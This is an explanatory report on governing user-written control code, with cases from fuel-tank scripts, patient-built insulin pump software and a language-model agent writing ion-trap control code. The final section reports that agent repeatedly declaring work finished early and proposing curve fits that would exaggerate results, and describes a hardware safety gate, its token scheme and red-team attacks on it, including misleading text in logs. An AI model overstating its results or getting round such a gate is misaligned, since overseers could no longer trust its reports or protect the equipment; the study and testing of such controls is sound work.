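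The reset button has a similar gap. If it jams, or an impatient operator tapes it down, the latch never holds, and the valve reopens as soon as the level drops a little. The program still follows the rule exactly. A better rule would respond only at the moment someone presses the button. That requires a second stored bit to record whether the button was already down, which raises the number of cases to 64. The extra tests take another hour, but people will only know to ask for them if they have foreseen that the button might stay down.

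Tools for checking code can create false confidence. Traceability shows that each part of the program is based on a requirement, but not that the requirement is sensible. IFA wants programming systems to detect as many errors as possible, from the plant's configuration to the loading of the program, because many of the people who write the programs probably cannot find the errors themselves. But it also says that such features only support the people responsible.

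Testing the requirement before anyone relies on it can expose some of these mistakes. Germinario and colleagues recommend simulating a model of the safety function and generating the code only once the model behaves as intended, and the airport controllers had a simulation for trying out their rules. The petrol company could replay last year's deliveries through the trip and see when it would have closed the valve. If it would have closed during a normal delivery, the limit is probably too low. But the replay covers only what happened last year. If no switch was away for repair during a delivery, the replay won't test that case, and it will have to be identified through the hazard analysis and by people who know the plant.

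## Insulin pumps: a case in which all three policies were tried

Patients who wear insulin pumps know them best, just as the engineers at a petrol depot know their plant best. The manufacturers' approved pumps made no provision for user-written code, but some patients wrote software to run their own pumps and shared it without asking any authority to review it. The FDA then changed its approval process, and in January 2023 it cleared an app based on the patients' code.

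### How the control loop can injure

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system helps control glucose with a sensor that measures it in the fluid under the skin, an algorithm that calculates an insulin dose, and a pump that delivers the dose through a thin tube. The algorithm adjusts the dose every five minutes, according to Medical Xpress' *'Open source' automated insulin delivery systems help people with type 1 diabetes* (2022).

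The simplest rule for bringing down a high reading is:

correction dose = (measured glucose − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40. If the sensor reads 190, the rule gives two units. But if the true level is 130, two units will lower it to 50, which is dangerously low. Real algorithms also allow for meals and for earlier insulin that hasn't acted yet, but they depend on the same reading.

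An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. According to Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, patient-built systems typically use five to seven hours as the duration of rapid-acting insulin, so an excessive dose at bedtime can keep lowering glucose for most of the night. Too little insulin is also dangerous. The FDA lists severe low blood sugar, coma, diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood) and death as possible results of wrong doses.

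The nearest equivalent to the petrol tank's independent overfill trip is a patient who wakes up and eats some sugar.

### Patients find a way in

Pump makers let users change settings but gave them no way to add a dosing algorithm. In 2011, a demonstration at a security conference showed that a MiniMed pump would accept remote commands. This security weakness also gave patients a way to control the pump from another device.

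Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked an older pump to a glucose sensor. They published the code in 2015 so that anyone could build a system from it (The Hospitalist, 2022). Their project, OpenAPS, runs on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. Loop runs on an iPhone and was first developed by Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb, according to Stanford Health Care. AndroidAPS runs on an Android phone. Patients were using all three before the FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016.

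Braune and colleagues estimated in 2021 that more than 10,000 people used such systems, at least a fifth of them aged 19 or younger. In one survey, nearly all users gave better long-term health, less daily burden and better sleep as reasons for building one, and many also mentioned lack of access to approved technology. Users do not have to write any code. Guides explain how to download it, build the app and enter the right settings, and some people get a friend to do it.

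This was an unrestricted policy, though the volunteer developers tested major changes before releasing them and let some users try experimental versions. The testing was voluntary, like the customs for scripts at Fermilab, and any user could run an altered copy.

The patients' software relied on a security weakness found only in certain pumps. Several Medtronic models work with the software only if they have old firmware, so users may depend on pumps that are second-hand or out of warranty. Fixing the weakness blocks patients as well as attackers. Braune and colleagues want manufacturers to offer a secure way to send remote commands to modern pumps under warranty.

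### Safeguards in the patients' software

Loss of contact between the devices is one of the problems users report most often. The software therefore changes the pump's delivery rate for only 15 to 60 minutes at a time. If the phone stops sending commands, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its programmed background rate.

Suppose this rate is 1 unit an hour, and the algorithm raises it to 3 units an hour for 30 minutes just before the phone's battery dies. The patient gets at most one extra unit, which lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in the earlier example. If the higher rate had no time limit, the pump would deliver 16 extra units during an eight-hour night, which could kill the patient.

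An interrupted loop, like an aborted spacecraft script, needs a safe state to fall back on. The patients' developers chose ordinary pump operation without the algorithm, which leaves users with the risks they had before they used the loop. The loop no longer prevents low glucose, but it also does not leave the pump running at an unusual rate.

The software also limits doses. Users can set a maximum hourly rate and, depending on the system, a maximum single dose or a maximum amount of insulin active in the body at once. Loop stops all delivery if the measured or forecast glucose falls below a chosen threshold. OpenAPS makes several glucose forecasts and acts to keep the lowest one from falling below the target range. AndroidAPS requires new users to complete a series of learning objectives over several weeks and enables advanced features gradually.

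These limits cannot fully protect against a faulty sensor. An accurate reading of 270 mg/dL calls for four units under the simple rule, so the limit has to allow at least four. If the sensor reads 270 when the true level is 130, the software can deliver the same four units, enough to lower glucose by 160 mg/dL. A limit low enough to make every false reading harmless would also prevent the system from treating many real highs.

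### The 2019 overdose

In May 2019, the FDA warned patients and clinicians against diabetes devices it had not authorised, after receiving a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical attention (FDA, 2019). The patient had an authorised glucose sensor, but an unauthorised program converted its signal into glucose values. MedTech Dive reports that these values went to an unauthorised dosing system, which gave too much insulin after repeated false high readings.

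MedTech Intelligence reported that the FDA could not tell whether those readings had caused the overdose or whether the dosing software had also malfunctioned. Either way, the case fits the hazard that dose limits protect poorly against. Braune and colleagues later recommended using only sensors that exceed the FDA's requirements for automated dosing, where these are available.

One report is not enough to estimate how often such overdoses happen. The maker of a commercial system must forward reports of harm to the authorities. Users of patient-written software can report to the same authorities or to the volunteer developers, but no manufacturer is required to collect and forward their reports.

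The FDA accused some manufacturers of marketing unauthorised devices illegally. It advised patients to use only devices it had reviewed, and to talk to their doctors. The diabetes charity JDRF replied that people considering a do-it-yourself system should weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. It pointed out that most people with type 1 diabetes were missing their glucose goals with available treatments, so refusing the software had risks too.

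### The CREATE trial

There was still no randomised trial when Braune and colleagues wrote their guidance. The first was CREATE, in New Zealand. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Dana Lewis and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 48 children and 49 adults to either a version of AndroidAPS or a sensor and pump with no algorithm connecting them. The participants knew which treatment they had.

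The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of a 24-week trial.

| | AndroidAPS | Sensor and pump alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44 | 53 |
| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range at the end | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Severe low blood sugar | None | None |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. The researchers found no sign that children and adults benefited differently. Milder episodes of low glucose did not increase, according to AJMC, a health-care journal. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because their devices had connection problems.

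This is good evidence that the algorithm works. It also resolves one doubt about earlier studies, whose participants had chosen the software themselves and may have been unusually skilled. Most people in CREATE were new to automated delivery, according to The Hospitalist.

But CREATE tested one modified version of AndroidAPS with one pre-production pump model. It therefore resembled a test of a certified baseline, and cannot show what happens when patients combine other devices or change the code. It also did not compare AndroidAPS with an approved automated system.

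Participants had also volunteered for a trial and may have had better support than most patients get. Braune and colleagues point out that research staff often give more training than manufacturers do, and that trial participants receive far more care than the usual visit every three or four months. A patient who builds the system at home may have no one to call when a setting is wrong.

The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Forty-four people for 24 weeks amount to about 20 years of use. If users had an average of one severe event per 20 years of use, a trial this size would have had a better than one-in-three chance of recording none. Among 10,000 users, that rate would mean 500 severe events a year. People with ordinary pumps have such events too, so it would take a much larger trial to show whether the software makes them more or less common.

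The researchers followed participants for another 24 weeks, during which the control group switched to the open-source system. The extension provided longer-term data on the software but left no control group for comparison. Most participants also changed to a different pump, so the extension tested new hardware as well as longer use.

### Who is responsible for a dose

In the 2019 overdose, the maker of the authorised sensor could have argued that someone else's program had converted its signal. The developers of that program could have blamed the dosing software, whose developers could have pointed to the false readings. The patient had chosen to connect these components. Braune and colleagues list regulators, manufacturers, clinics, clinicians, programmers, patients and carers as potentially accountable, and found no legal precedent for dividing responsibility among them.

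Clinicians may share the blame if they help with an unapproved system and it harms the patient, but they may fail in their duty of care if they refuse to discuss a treatment that could help. Approval would make support easier to find but would not fully resolve this dilemma, because clinicians can be liable for harm from approved devices too. According to a commentary summarised in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023), patients without an approved system need a clinician who is willing to learn about theirs.

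Braune and colleagues consulted 44 health professionals and four legal experts in more than 20 countries for their consensus statement, printed in January 2022. Under its recommendations, clinicians should support patients who choose these systems or refer them to someone who can. They should also tell patients that no regulator has approved the software, and document the conversation in writing. The record can include a disclaimer that the clinic takes no responsibility for the system.

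The statement asks makers of all automated systems to disclose how those systems work, and regulators to consider evidence from everyday use and simplify the approval of algorithm updates. It does not ask clinicians to break local law or to prefer patient-written software to commercial systems.

Nine professional organisations endorsed the statement, but AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers* notes that Australia's main diabetes bodies did not. Eight of the statement's 12 authors had personal experience of using open-source systems, which made them better informed about the software but perhaps also more favourable to it.

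Much of their argument depends on respect for patients' choices. That argument is stronger for an adult with an insulin pump than for an engineer at a petrol depot, because the adult accepts a risk to themselves, while the engineer's script could injure colleagues and neighbours who never agreed to it. Children are a harder case, since a parent builds the system that gives the child insulin. Braune and colleagues ask for the child's agreement and involvement, and advise clinicians to check what the law requires.

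### Approving the loop in parts

By the time of its 2019 warning, the FDA had begun to offer an alternative to reviewing the whole loop as one product. It created separate classes for the sensor, pump and algorithm, so that devices from different companies could work together.

| Part | What it must do | First product authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Measure glucose accurately and safely enough for insulin dosing | Dexcom G6, March 2018 |
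| Alternate controller-enabled pump | Work safely with more than one dosing algorithm | Tandem t:slim X2, February 2019 |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculate doses and send them to a compatible pump | Tandem Control-IQ, December 2019 |

Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software, explains the classes similarly. The dates come from ACP's *FDA clears marketing of first interoperable insulin pump* (2019), Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) and Hoag, a Californian hospital group.

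In 2018 Tidepool announced that it would take a version of Loop through this process. The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and decided on it 767 days later, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. In its clearance letter, dated 23 January, the FDA (2023) classified Tidepool Loop as an interoperable controller.

Part of the supporting evidence came from people who were already using the patients' version or starting to use it. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users aged 1 to 71 for six months. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the rise Loop caused. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, still lists the wider research project among the evidence for the clearance. Unrestricted use thus produced data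 that helped Tidepool get the software cleared.

The cleared app can change the background rate automatically, but it needs the user's confirmation before giving a larger dose to correct high glucose, according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023). In the terms used for the tank, the code actuates changes to the background rate but only advises on the larger doses.

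A safety threshold also accounts for how long insulin lasts. For the first three hours of the forecast, the threshold equals the user's chosen safety limit. It then rises, reaching the middle of the target range at six hours. With a safety limit of 80 mg/dL and a target range of 100 to 120, it would start at 80 and end at 110.

This arrangement only partly fits the adapted policy. Users can combine devices that meet criteria set in advance, but they cannot rewrite the algorithm and keep the clearance. Unlike an airline with its temperature reports, a patient who wants Tidepool Loop to work differently has to wait for Tidepool to change it and, if the change is significant, for the FDA to review it. The FDA adapted its process to accept software that patients had written, which then became part of a certified baseline.

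Clearance did not give patients a pump to use with the app. Braune and colleagues had warned that no authority could force manufacturers to cooperate. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that, after the decision, Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plan for a compatible pump, and Insulet, another manufacturer, put its resources into its own system.

### The position in 2026

In 2024 the FDA cleared a pump based on the patients' work, and it became available across the United States in March 2026, 11 years after Loop first appeared. Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Brings twiist™ Nationwide, Redefining Automated Insulin Delivery Category with Industry-First Innovation* (2026) describes the pump's algorithm as based on Tidepool Loop. Users can choose between sensors from two companies.

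Approved systems now meet more of the needs that led patients to build their own. The FDA has cleared Control-IQ+, the current version of Tandem's algorithm, for use during pregnancy, when insulin needs change greatly. In the trial that supported that decision, women using Control-IQ spent about three more hours a day in the stricter glucose range for pregnancy than women on their usual treatment, according to Tandem Diabetes Care. In November, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a pump without tubing that can adjust insulin every five minutes.

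Some features still reach approved products years after patients have them. By 2021, AndroidAPS could give small extra doses automatically, and users could try running it without entering their meals. In July 2026, Tidepool submitted to the FDA a new version of Tidepool Loop that would add automatic extra doses. It plans to handle unannounced meals in the version after that and has funding for a randomised trial of the feature. The delay has a purpose, since Braune and colleagues warned that unannounced meals could cause high glucose unless users followed a strict diet.

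The clearance covers Tidepool's own app, but not OpenAPS, AndroidAPS or the versions of Loop that patients build from the shared code. Patients who want features that the FDA has not yet reviewed must still either wait or use unapproved software.

Approved parts can fail too. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, which could lead people to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. Newser's *FDA Issues Warning on Glucose Monitors* reports that Abbott traced the fault to one production line and about 3 million sensors in the United States. Volunteers who find a fault in patient-written software can publish a warning and a correction, but each user has to see the warning and update the system by hand.

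## How an organisation can choose among the three policies

The policy on user-written code for insulin pumps went from a ban to unrestricted use to an adapted approval process over about a decade, and nobody planned the sequence. An organisation can choose a policy in advance by asking six questions about each kind of code its users want to write. The first question is what the code can affect, because if it cannot do serious harm, the organisation can skip the rest.

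| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the code cause or hide serious harm, whatever its author intended? | Go to 2 | Leave it unrestricted |
| 2. Can a boundary prevent that harm without relying on the author? | Adapt: admit any code inside the boundary, subject to 4 to 6 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Can someone check everything the code could do? | Adapt: admit each program that passes, subject to 4 to 6 | Forbid it |
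| 4. Will a named person verify the code and answer for it? | Go to 5 | Forbid it until someone will |
| 5. Do needs change faster than the manufacturer can supply approved changes? | Go to 6 | Forbid it and order the change |
| 6. Can someone undo a bad change before it does harm? | Review lightly and try it in service | Review fully before use |

### Reach, boundaries and complete checks

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a new standard for changes to control systems on North America's power grid, starts from a version of the reach question. Companies must authorise any change that alters how a cyber security control behaves, which includes a new password policy but not a user changing a password.

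The US energy regulator, FERC, approved this standard and ten others in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The older rules relied on a recorded baseline for each device, which works poorly for virtual machines because operators can create, copy and delete them at any time. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), the new standards take effect on 1 July 2028, but companies can adopt them earlier. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the same date for Ontario.

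The standard covers only security. Installing a script on a grid controller might need authorisation, since new software can affect security controls. But the checks that follow would cover firewalls, logs and passwords, which could all keep working even if the script opened the wrong circuit breaker. A grid operator has to check separately what equipment the code can operate.

To judge a boundary, the company can assume that the code's author is careless or malicious and list the harms the code could still cause. For the tank script, the independent overfill trip stops an overflow but not the pressure surge from shutting the inlet valve too fast. If certified code fixes the valve's closing speed at a slow, safe rate, a wrong command only interrupts a delivery. The company can accept that, so it no longer has to know exactly how the script makes its forecast.

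Without such a boundary, the script would have to pass a complete check, as the overfill trip's program can with its 32 cases. The forecast script cannot pass one, so the company would have to forbid it and ask the manufacturer or another expert for an approved version.

### Who verifies the code and answers for it

European air traffic rules require the organisation that wants a change to show that the change is safe. Grauers (2023), an air traffic expert at EASA, outlines the process in *Change management in the EU regulatory framework*. The air traffic provider notifies its national authority of the change, identifies the hazards, sets measurable safety criteria and builds an argument that the change will meet them. The authority must review the argument if its complexity, or the severity of the possible consequences, is significant or unfamiliar to the provider.

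At the end of a review, the authority approves or rejects the provider's argument, but does not approve the change itself. It can attach conditions or approve one part first, such as installing the equipment. After the change, the provider monitors whether the assumptions in its argument hold.

The rules can allow routine changes without prior approval. AACR, Romania's aviation authority, must examine and approve some changes in advance but need not examine others, though the provider has to notify it of both. EASA explains that a manufacturer must tell it about even minor changes to certified ground equipment, while the provider follows a procedure agreed with its own authority, and that procedure may or may not require prior approval.

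EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019) quotes a further duty, to inform other service providers affected by a planned change and, where feasible, other aviation businesses. The petrol company could adopt this duty, since whoever pumps petrol into its tank should know that a script may close the valve during a delivery.

An organisation that hires a contractor remains responsible for the work. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new grid standards, points out that companies must demonstrate compliance even for functions that contractors perform, and may need a contractor's records overnight during an audit. If a contractor writes a plant's scripts, the contract should give the plant access to those records.

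The plant should assign the reviewer for a script rather than let the engineer choose a colleague to check it. Ferreira and colleagues note that vendors seeking a Common Criteria certificate choose their own testing laboratory, and may pick one that is cheaper, quicker or less thorough. An engineer who can choose the reviewer has a similar temptation.

An organisation also needs a way to handle cases that its rules do not fit. NERC proposed letting a grid company choose its own equally effective alternative when its system cannot perform a required action. FERC accepted this but worried that neither it nor NERC would see how companies used the exception. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each use and give FERC at least a yearly summary of anonymised totals. FERC did not insist on approving every exception in advance. A plant could treat scripts that slightly exceed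 its limits in the same way, provided the possible harm is small.

### How fast needs change, and how fast mistakes do harm

An adapted policy takes time and money to set up. If the petrol company wants one new function every five years and the manufacturer can supply it in eight and a half months, waiting is probably cheaper. Fermilab's operators could not wait that long, because their experiments can change requirements weekly.

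If changes are frequent, an organisation can authorise a system to make them instead of authorising each one. Under CIP-010-5, a company can show that it authorised a change by producing a record that it authorised a system to make such changes automatically. Someone still has to verify that the altered security controls work.

Whether a mistake can wait to be found in service depends on a comparison of times:

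time to notice + time to undo < time until harm

Suppose the script wrongly leaves the inlet valve open while the level is rising 2 cm a minute. An operator looks at the tank every 15 minutes and needs five minutes to switch off the script and take over the valve, which then takes two minutes to close. In those 22 minutes the level can rise 44 cm. With the limit at 9.0 m, the operator can be sure of preventing an overflow only if the fault begins below 8.56 m. The script usually acts at levels well above that, so the company should review it fully before use.

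The same comparison applies to periodic checks. NERC requires companies to check the grid's most critical systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, where the systems allow it. Such a check could find a forgotten script, but it would come too late to stop one that fills a tank in half an hour.

### Different policies for different layers

The petrol company can apply all three policies at once. It can forbid users to alter the controller's firmware or the overfill trip. It can adapt to user-written code on the ordinary controller by letting scripts read levels and request valve closures through certified code. It can also let engineers write any code they like to work with a copy of last month's readings on an office computer.

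A tool can move from one layer to another without anyone editing it. The forecast on the office computer would do so if the night shift started closing valves based on it. The company therefore has to ask the first question again whenever people change how they use a tool or change its code.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Sometimes the questions leave more than one acceptable policy, or the managers disagree about the answers. A rough calculation can then show what they disagree about:

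yearly net value = N × (b − r − f × (1 − d) × h)

Here N is the number of tools, b is the yearly benefit of each and r is the yearly cost of reviewing it. f is the share of tools with a harmful fault, d is the share of those faulty tools that someone catches, and h is the average yearly harm from a faulty tool that no one catches. Confinement lowers h, a restricted language lowers f, and review raises d but also raises r.

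Suppose the company receives 51 requests, one for the tank script and 50 for similar tools. The inputs below are invented, although two have some basis. The 10% fault rate is the earlier estimate for a ten-line script, treating every fault as harmful. The 60% figure is the average share of errors that inspectors found in the spreadsheet experiments.

Under the ban, the manufacturer supplies none of the tools that year, but engineers build 20 of them unofficially in spreadsheets. Each of these is worth £2,500 instead of £4,000, because someone has to copy the readings by hand. Each also has a 10% chance of a harmful fault, which nobody catches and which costs £30,000. Under the adapted policy, 41 requests fit within the limits, and engineers build four of the other ten unofficially, about the same proportion as under the ban. Building and maintaining the boundary costs £40,000 a year. This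 cost is not in the formula and is subtracted separately in the table.

| | Forbidding | Unrestricted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools (N) | 0 | 51 | 41 |
| Benefit of each (b) | – | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Review of each (r) | – | £0 | £1,000 |
| Share with a harmful fault (f) | – | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those caught (d) | – | 0% | 60% |
| Harm from one missed (h) | – | £30,000 | £6,000 |
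| Value of permitted tools | £0 | £51,000 | £118,080 |
| Cost of the boundary | £0 | £0 | −£40,000 |
| Value of unofficial tools | −£10,000 | £0 | −£2,000 |
| Yearly total | −£10,000 | £51,000 | £76,080 |

The adapted policy ranks first here only because there are many requests. Each permitted tool is worth £2,880 after subtracting the costs of review and faults, so it takes 14 tools to cover the cost of the boundary. A depot that wants only the tank script would do better to buy a controller whose manufacturer has spread that cost over many customers than to build its own boundary.

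The choice between the adapted and unrestricted policies depends on the harm from a missed fault. Suppose this harm changes throughout the table, but confinement still cuts it to a fifth. If an unconfined fault costs less than about £24,500, the unrestricted policy is better than the adapted one, because the boundary and the reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. If the fault costs more than about £50,000, the unrestricted policy is worse than the ban.

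With 20 unofficial tools in use, the ban is never the best of the three policies. It would probably look better in the company's accounts than it is, because an accountant who didn't know about the spreadsheets would record the ban's value as zero. If engineers obeyed every refusal, the ban would be better than the adapted policy once an unconfined fault cost more than about £506,000.

Even then, a few unofficial tools could erase the ban's lead. If each fault cost £1 million and everyone obeyed the rules, the adapted policy would lose £81,000 a year and the ban would lose nothing. But each unofficial tool would lose an average of £97,500, so the ban would fall behind if engineers secretly built two of the 51 tools. Spreadsheets cannot command valves, so their faults may do less harm. If they did a tenth as much, it would take 14 unofficial tools to reverse the ranking. A manager who favours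 banning user-written code on dangerous equipment therefore needs a good estimate of how many people would get around the ban.

### Why the average can mislead

An average harm of £30,000 could mean that every missed fault costs £30,000, or that 999 in every 1,000 cost nothing and the other causes a £30 million fire. The formula gives the same result for both, but the company would be foolish to treat them alike.

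With 51 unrestricted tools and a 10% fault rate, about five faults go unnoticed each year. If one in 1,000 such faults causes a fire, the company can expect a fire about once in 196 years. Nearly every year, it will gain the full £204,000 from its tools and see no loss.

Experience will not correct a bad estimate quickly either. If its estimate is right, the company has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a fire. If faults were ten times as likely to cause a fire as estimated, that chance would still be about 60%, and managers might take ten years without a fire as proof that the policy was safe.

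A fire could also bankrupt the company or kill people, including neighbours who gain nothing from the scripts. No number of saved working hours makes up for that, so the company should first decide how often it can accept the worst outcome, then compare average values only among the policies that stay within that limit.

Suppose the limit is one fire in 1,000 years, and confinement makes a fire a fifth as likely instead of a fifth as costly. The unrestricted policy fails, with one fire in 196 years. The ban also fails, with one in 500 years, because of its 20 unofficial tools. The adapted policy passes, with one in about 1,770 years, and its four unofficial tools account for roughly 70% of the remaining risk.

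The figure of one in 1,000 is the weak point, because nobody could measure it at a single depot. If the true figure were one in 100, the adapted policy would fail as well. The safest response is to limit what the code can do, for example by letting scripts warn an operator but not command a valve, or to add another independent safeguard.

### Registers and risk grading

A company cannot make any of these estimates without knowing which tools its users have built. At the bank that Chambers and Hamill described in 2008, every manager had to list their department's critical applications in a register. For each application, the managers recorded the owner, the number of users, how often it changed and how it was checked.

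An application was critical if it met any of six criteria:

- people used it for financial or regulatory reporting
- it could materially affect the bank's financial statements
- people used it to decide on significant investments or spending
- it helped to run a core business function
- it supported decisions about earning revenue
- someone sent it outside the bank.

Chambers and Hamill preferred to grade a bank's spreadsheets by their possible consequences. They knew of a scheme that graded partly by complexity, but single transactions at the bank could exceed €1 billion, so even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss. A plant could take the same approach with its own criteria, such as whether a tool commands equipment or whether anyone uses its output to operate the plant.

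Keeping the register was hard. Managers listed too many applications or too few, and some tools had become so routine that nobody thought of them as applications any more. The bank threatened managers with sanctions from its internal auditors to make them cooperate. It also required them to consult the head of IT before their staff built anything new, which helped avoid duplicates.

Critical applications then had to meet minimum standards for testing, documentation, backup and control over versions, changes and access. Some could not, including a spreadsheet that compared the bank's trading records with its general ledger, using a recorded 400-line macro followed by a lot of manual editing. The bank could test it only by producing the whole report again by another method, so it had to rebuild the spreadsheet. An organisation that starts a register should set aside money for such cases, or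 managers will have a reason not to declare them.

Under a newer proposal, publishing a tool would also add it to the register. *Civil Servants as Builders* (Sharma, 2025) describes a platform for government staff who can program in Python or R but do not work in IT. They would upload their code to an internal site, which would save every version and record who uploaded, reviewed and approved it. The site would check that the code used only approved libraries and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no internet access and read-only access to databases. A colleague would then try the tool, and the site would publish it on the internal network.

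Sharma expects the process to take one to three days. If a tool needed an unlisted library, the IT security team would review the library once, and everyone could use it afterwards. In the formula, r would fall as N grew.

These are hopes, since Sharma has not built the platform and its example users are hypothetical, though the UK Ministry of Justice runs a similar platform for its analysts. In Sharma's scheme, a colleague checks only that a tool works and gives the expected output, so this check would not reveal what the tank script does when a gauge sticks. The platform would therefore suit the petrol company's office computer better than its controller.

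### Licensing the people who write the tools

An organisation could license the people who write tools instead of approving each tool. Chambers and Hamill thought the case for this was unanswerable, because a manager who is accountable for losses from a spreadsheet will want proof that the person running it is qualified. Training was clearly needed, since only five of the more than 70 regular users who came to their sessions on good spreadsheet practice had ever taken a course.

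The bank's senior managers disagreed about licences. They accepted that bus drivers should meet a higher standard than car drivers because the risks are greater, but were uncomfortable applying the same reasoning to spreadsheets. Chambers and Hamill settled for a voluntary course and examination, which they tried with seven users. Two months later, all seven said the course had changed how they worked.

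Seven volunteers' opinions do not show that licensing reduces errors, and nobody compared their spreadsheets before and after. The inspection study described earlier also gives reason to doubt that a licence could replace checking, since experienced developers missed many errors in a single spreadsheet. A licence makes more sense as a condition for writing certain kinds of code, such as scripts that command valves, with the boundary and the review still in place.

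After a change of executives, the project lost its support and stopped before the bank had decided. Individual managers had accepted responsibility for their own applications, but someone had to run the register, the training and the standards for the whole bank. The IT and operational risk departments were the obvious candidates, but neither would take the job.

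## Systems in which agents already write control code

Courses and licences are meant for people, but automated agents may now write new tools too. At Duke University, an agent writes code for an ion trap, an apparatus that holds charged atoms in a vacuum so that physicists can probe them with lasers. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes new experiments from scratch, whereas earlier automated systems for such equipment mostly adjusted the settings of experiments that researchers had already coded.

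*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate placed between the agent and the equipment because unchecked code could damage the trap. ARTIQ is the laboratory's control software, which times laser and radio pulses to the nanosecond. The gate protects the hardware if the agent makes mistakes or follows misleading text in a log file. It has no safety certification, and the researchers do not claim one.

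### How the gate works

The agent can send requests only to the gate, which forwards a request if it carries an authorisation token. Each token is tied to the exact contents of one request, so the agent needs a new token if it changes even a single character of a script.

For most scripts, the gate issues the token itself after two checks. It first searches the code for known dangerous constructs, such as commands that start other programs on the host computer. It then runs the script on a separate machine, in a simulator that records every frequency, voltage and pulse the script would send to the real devices. The gate compares each of these with the limits the operator has set for that device. It does not use a language model for this decision, so the agent cannot change the result by arguing for its script.

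| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Script whose operations all stay within the limits | Gate approves it automatically |
| Script with any value beyond a limit | Gate blocks it |
| Script that the simulator cannot settle either way | A person decides |
| Switching off the field that holds the ions | A person decides |
| Any command to an instrument outside the simulator | A person decides |
| Opening the valve that lets oxygen into the chamber | Gate always refuses |
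| Heating the oven that supplies the atoms | Agent has no connection to it |

A person's token can allow repeated use up to a quota, and the operator can revoke it at any time.

The simulator has no ions to measure, so it returns a count of zero whenever a script reads the light detector. A script that acts on a reading therefore follows only one of its possible paths in the simulator. If each of 20 readings could send the script one of two ways, there would be more than a million paths, and the gate would have checked one. For this reason, the gate rejects scripts that act on readings when it detects them. The agent's experiments avoid the problem by fixing every hardware operation in advance and analysing the results between runs.

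The petrol company's tank script could not avoid this, because it exists to act on a reading. If a simulator always reported an empty tank, the script would never command the valve, and the record of its operations would look harmless.

### What the agent built

The agent built a set of calibration experiments in five stages. Operators began each stage with a one-sentence instruction and supplied facts such as the alignment of the lasers. Four stages needed no further advice. In the remaining stage, which cools the ions close to their lowest possible energy, operators told the agent to take more measurements and to test how well its curves fitted them. They also asked for a faster sequence, and the agent rewrote its code to shorten the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

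The last two experiments called the cooling and measuring code from the earlier stages as added tools, so a fault in one of these tools could affect everything built on it. The team never optimised the first cooling program separately, judging it good enough because a later experiment that used it gave results consistent with routine manual operation.

The next task was harder. Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ions, and the agent had to measure this disturbance and drive a coil to cancel it. Without correction, the signal from the ions collapsed after about 180 microseconds. With it, the signal lasted 1,483 microseconds, give or take 73. Another technique avoids the disturbance by starting each measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, and with that technique the signal lasted 1,497 microseconds. The agreement is good evidence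 that the coil cancelled the field.

The agent needed repeated guidance to reach this result. It began by adjusting the strength and timing of the whole correction, which helped until the improvement levelled off. The coil and its amplifier shift each frequency by a different amount, so no single delay could be right for all of them. The agent repeatedly declared that it had finished, and operators had to tell it to correct each frequency separately. They also had to point out curve fits that would have exaggerated the result.

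Wang and colleagues later put four of the questions behind this advice to the same model in fresh sessions, and it answered all four correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge but did not recognise when its approach was exhausted, perhaps because its earlier reasoning kept it on the same path. This evidence comes from one campaign. Answering a well-posed question is also easier than realising that it needs asking, and the researchers acknowledge that their test could not measure the second ability.

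The gate could not have helped, because a poor strategy can stay within every hardware limit. The gate would also let through an agent that declared the tank forecast accurate because a curve fit made the forecast look better than it was.

### Attacks on the gate

The team also installed the system on a second ion trap, at the University of Maryland, where it ran on the live control hardware but without any signal from ions. This shows that the software works with another laboratory's equipment, provided that equipment also uses ARTIQ, but not that the agent can calibrate a different experiment.

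The Maryland researchers ran 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests against their own gate. The gate rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including attempts spread over loops, and nobody managed to reuse a single-use token. The gate also approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the set. If those scripts were typical of the agent's work, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%.

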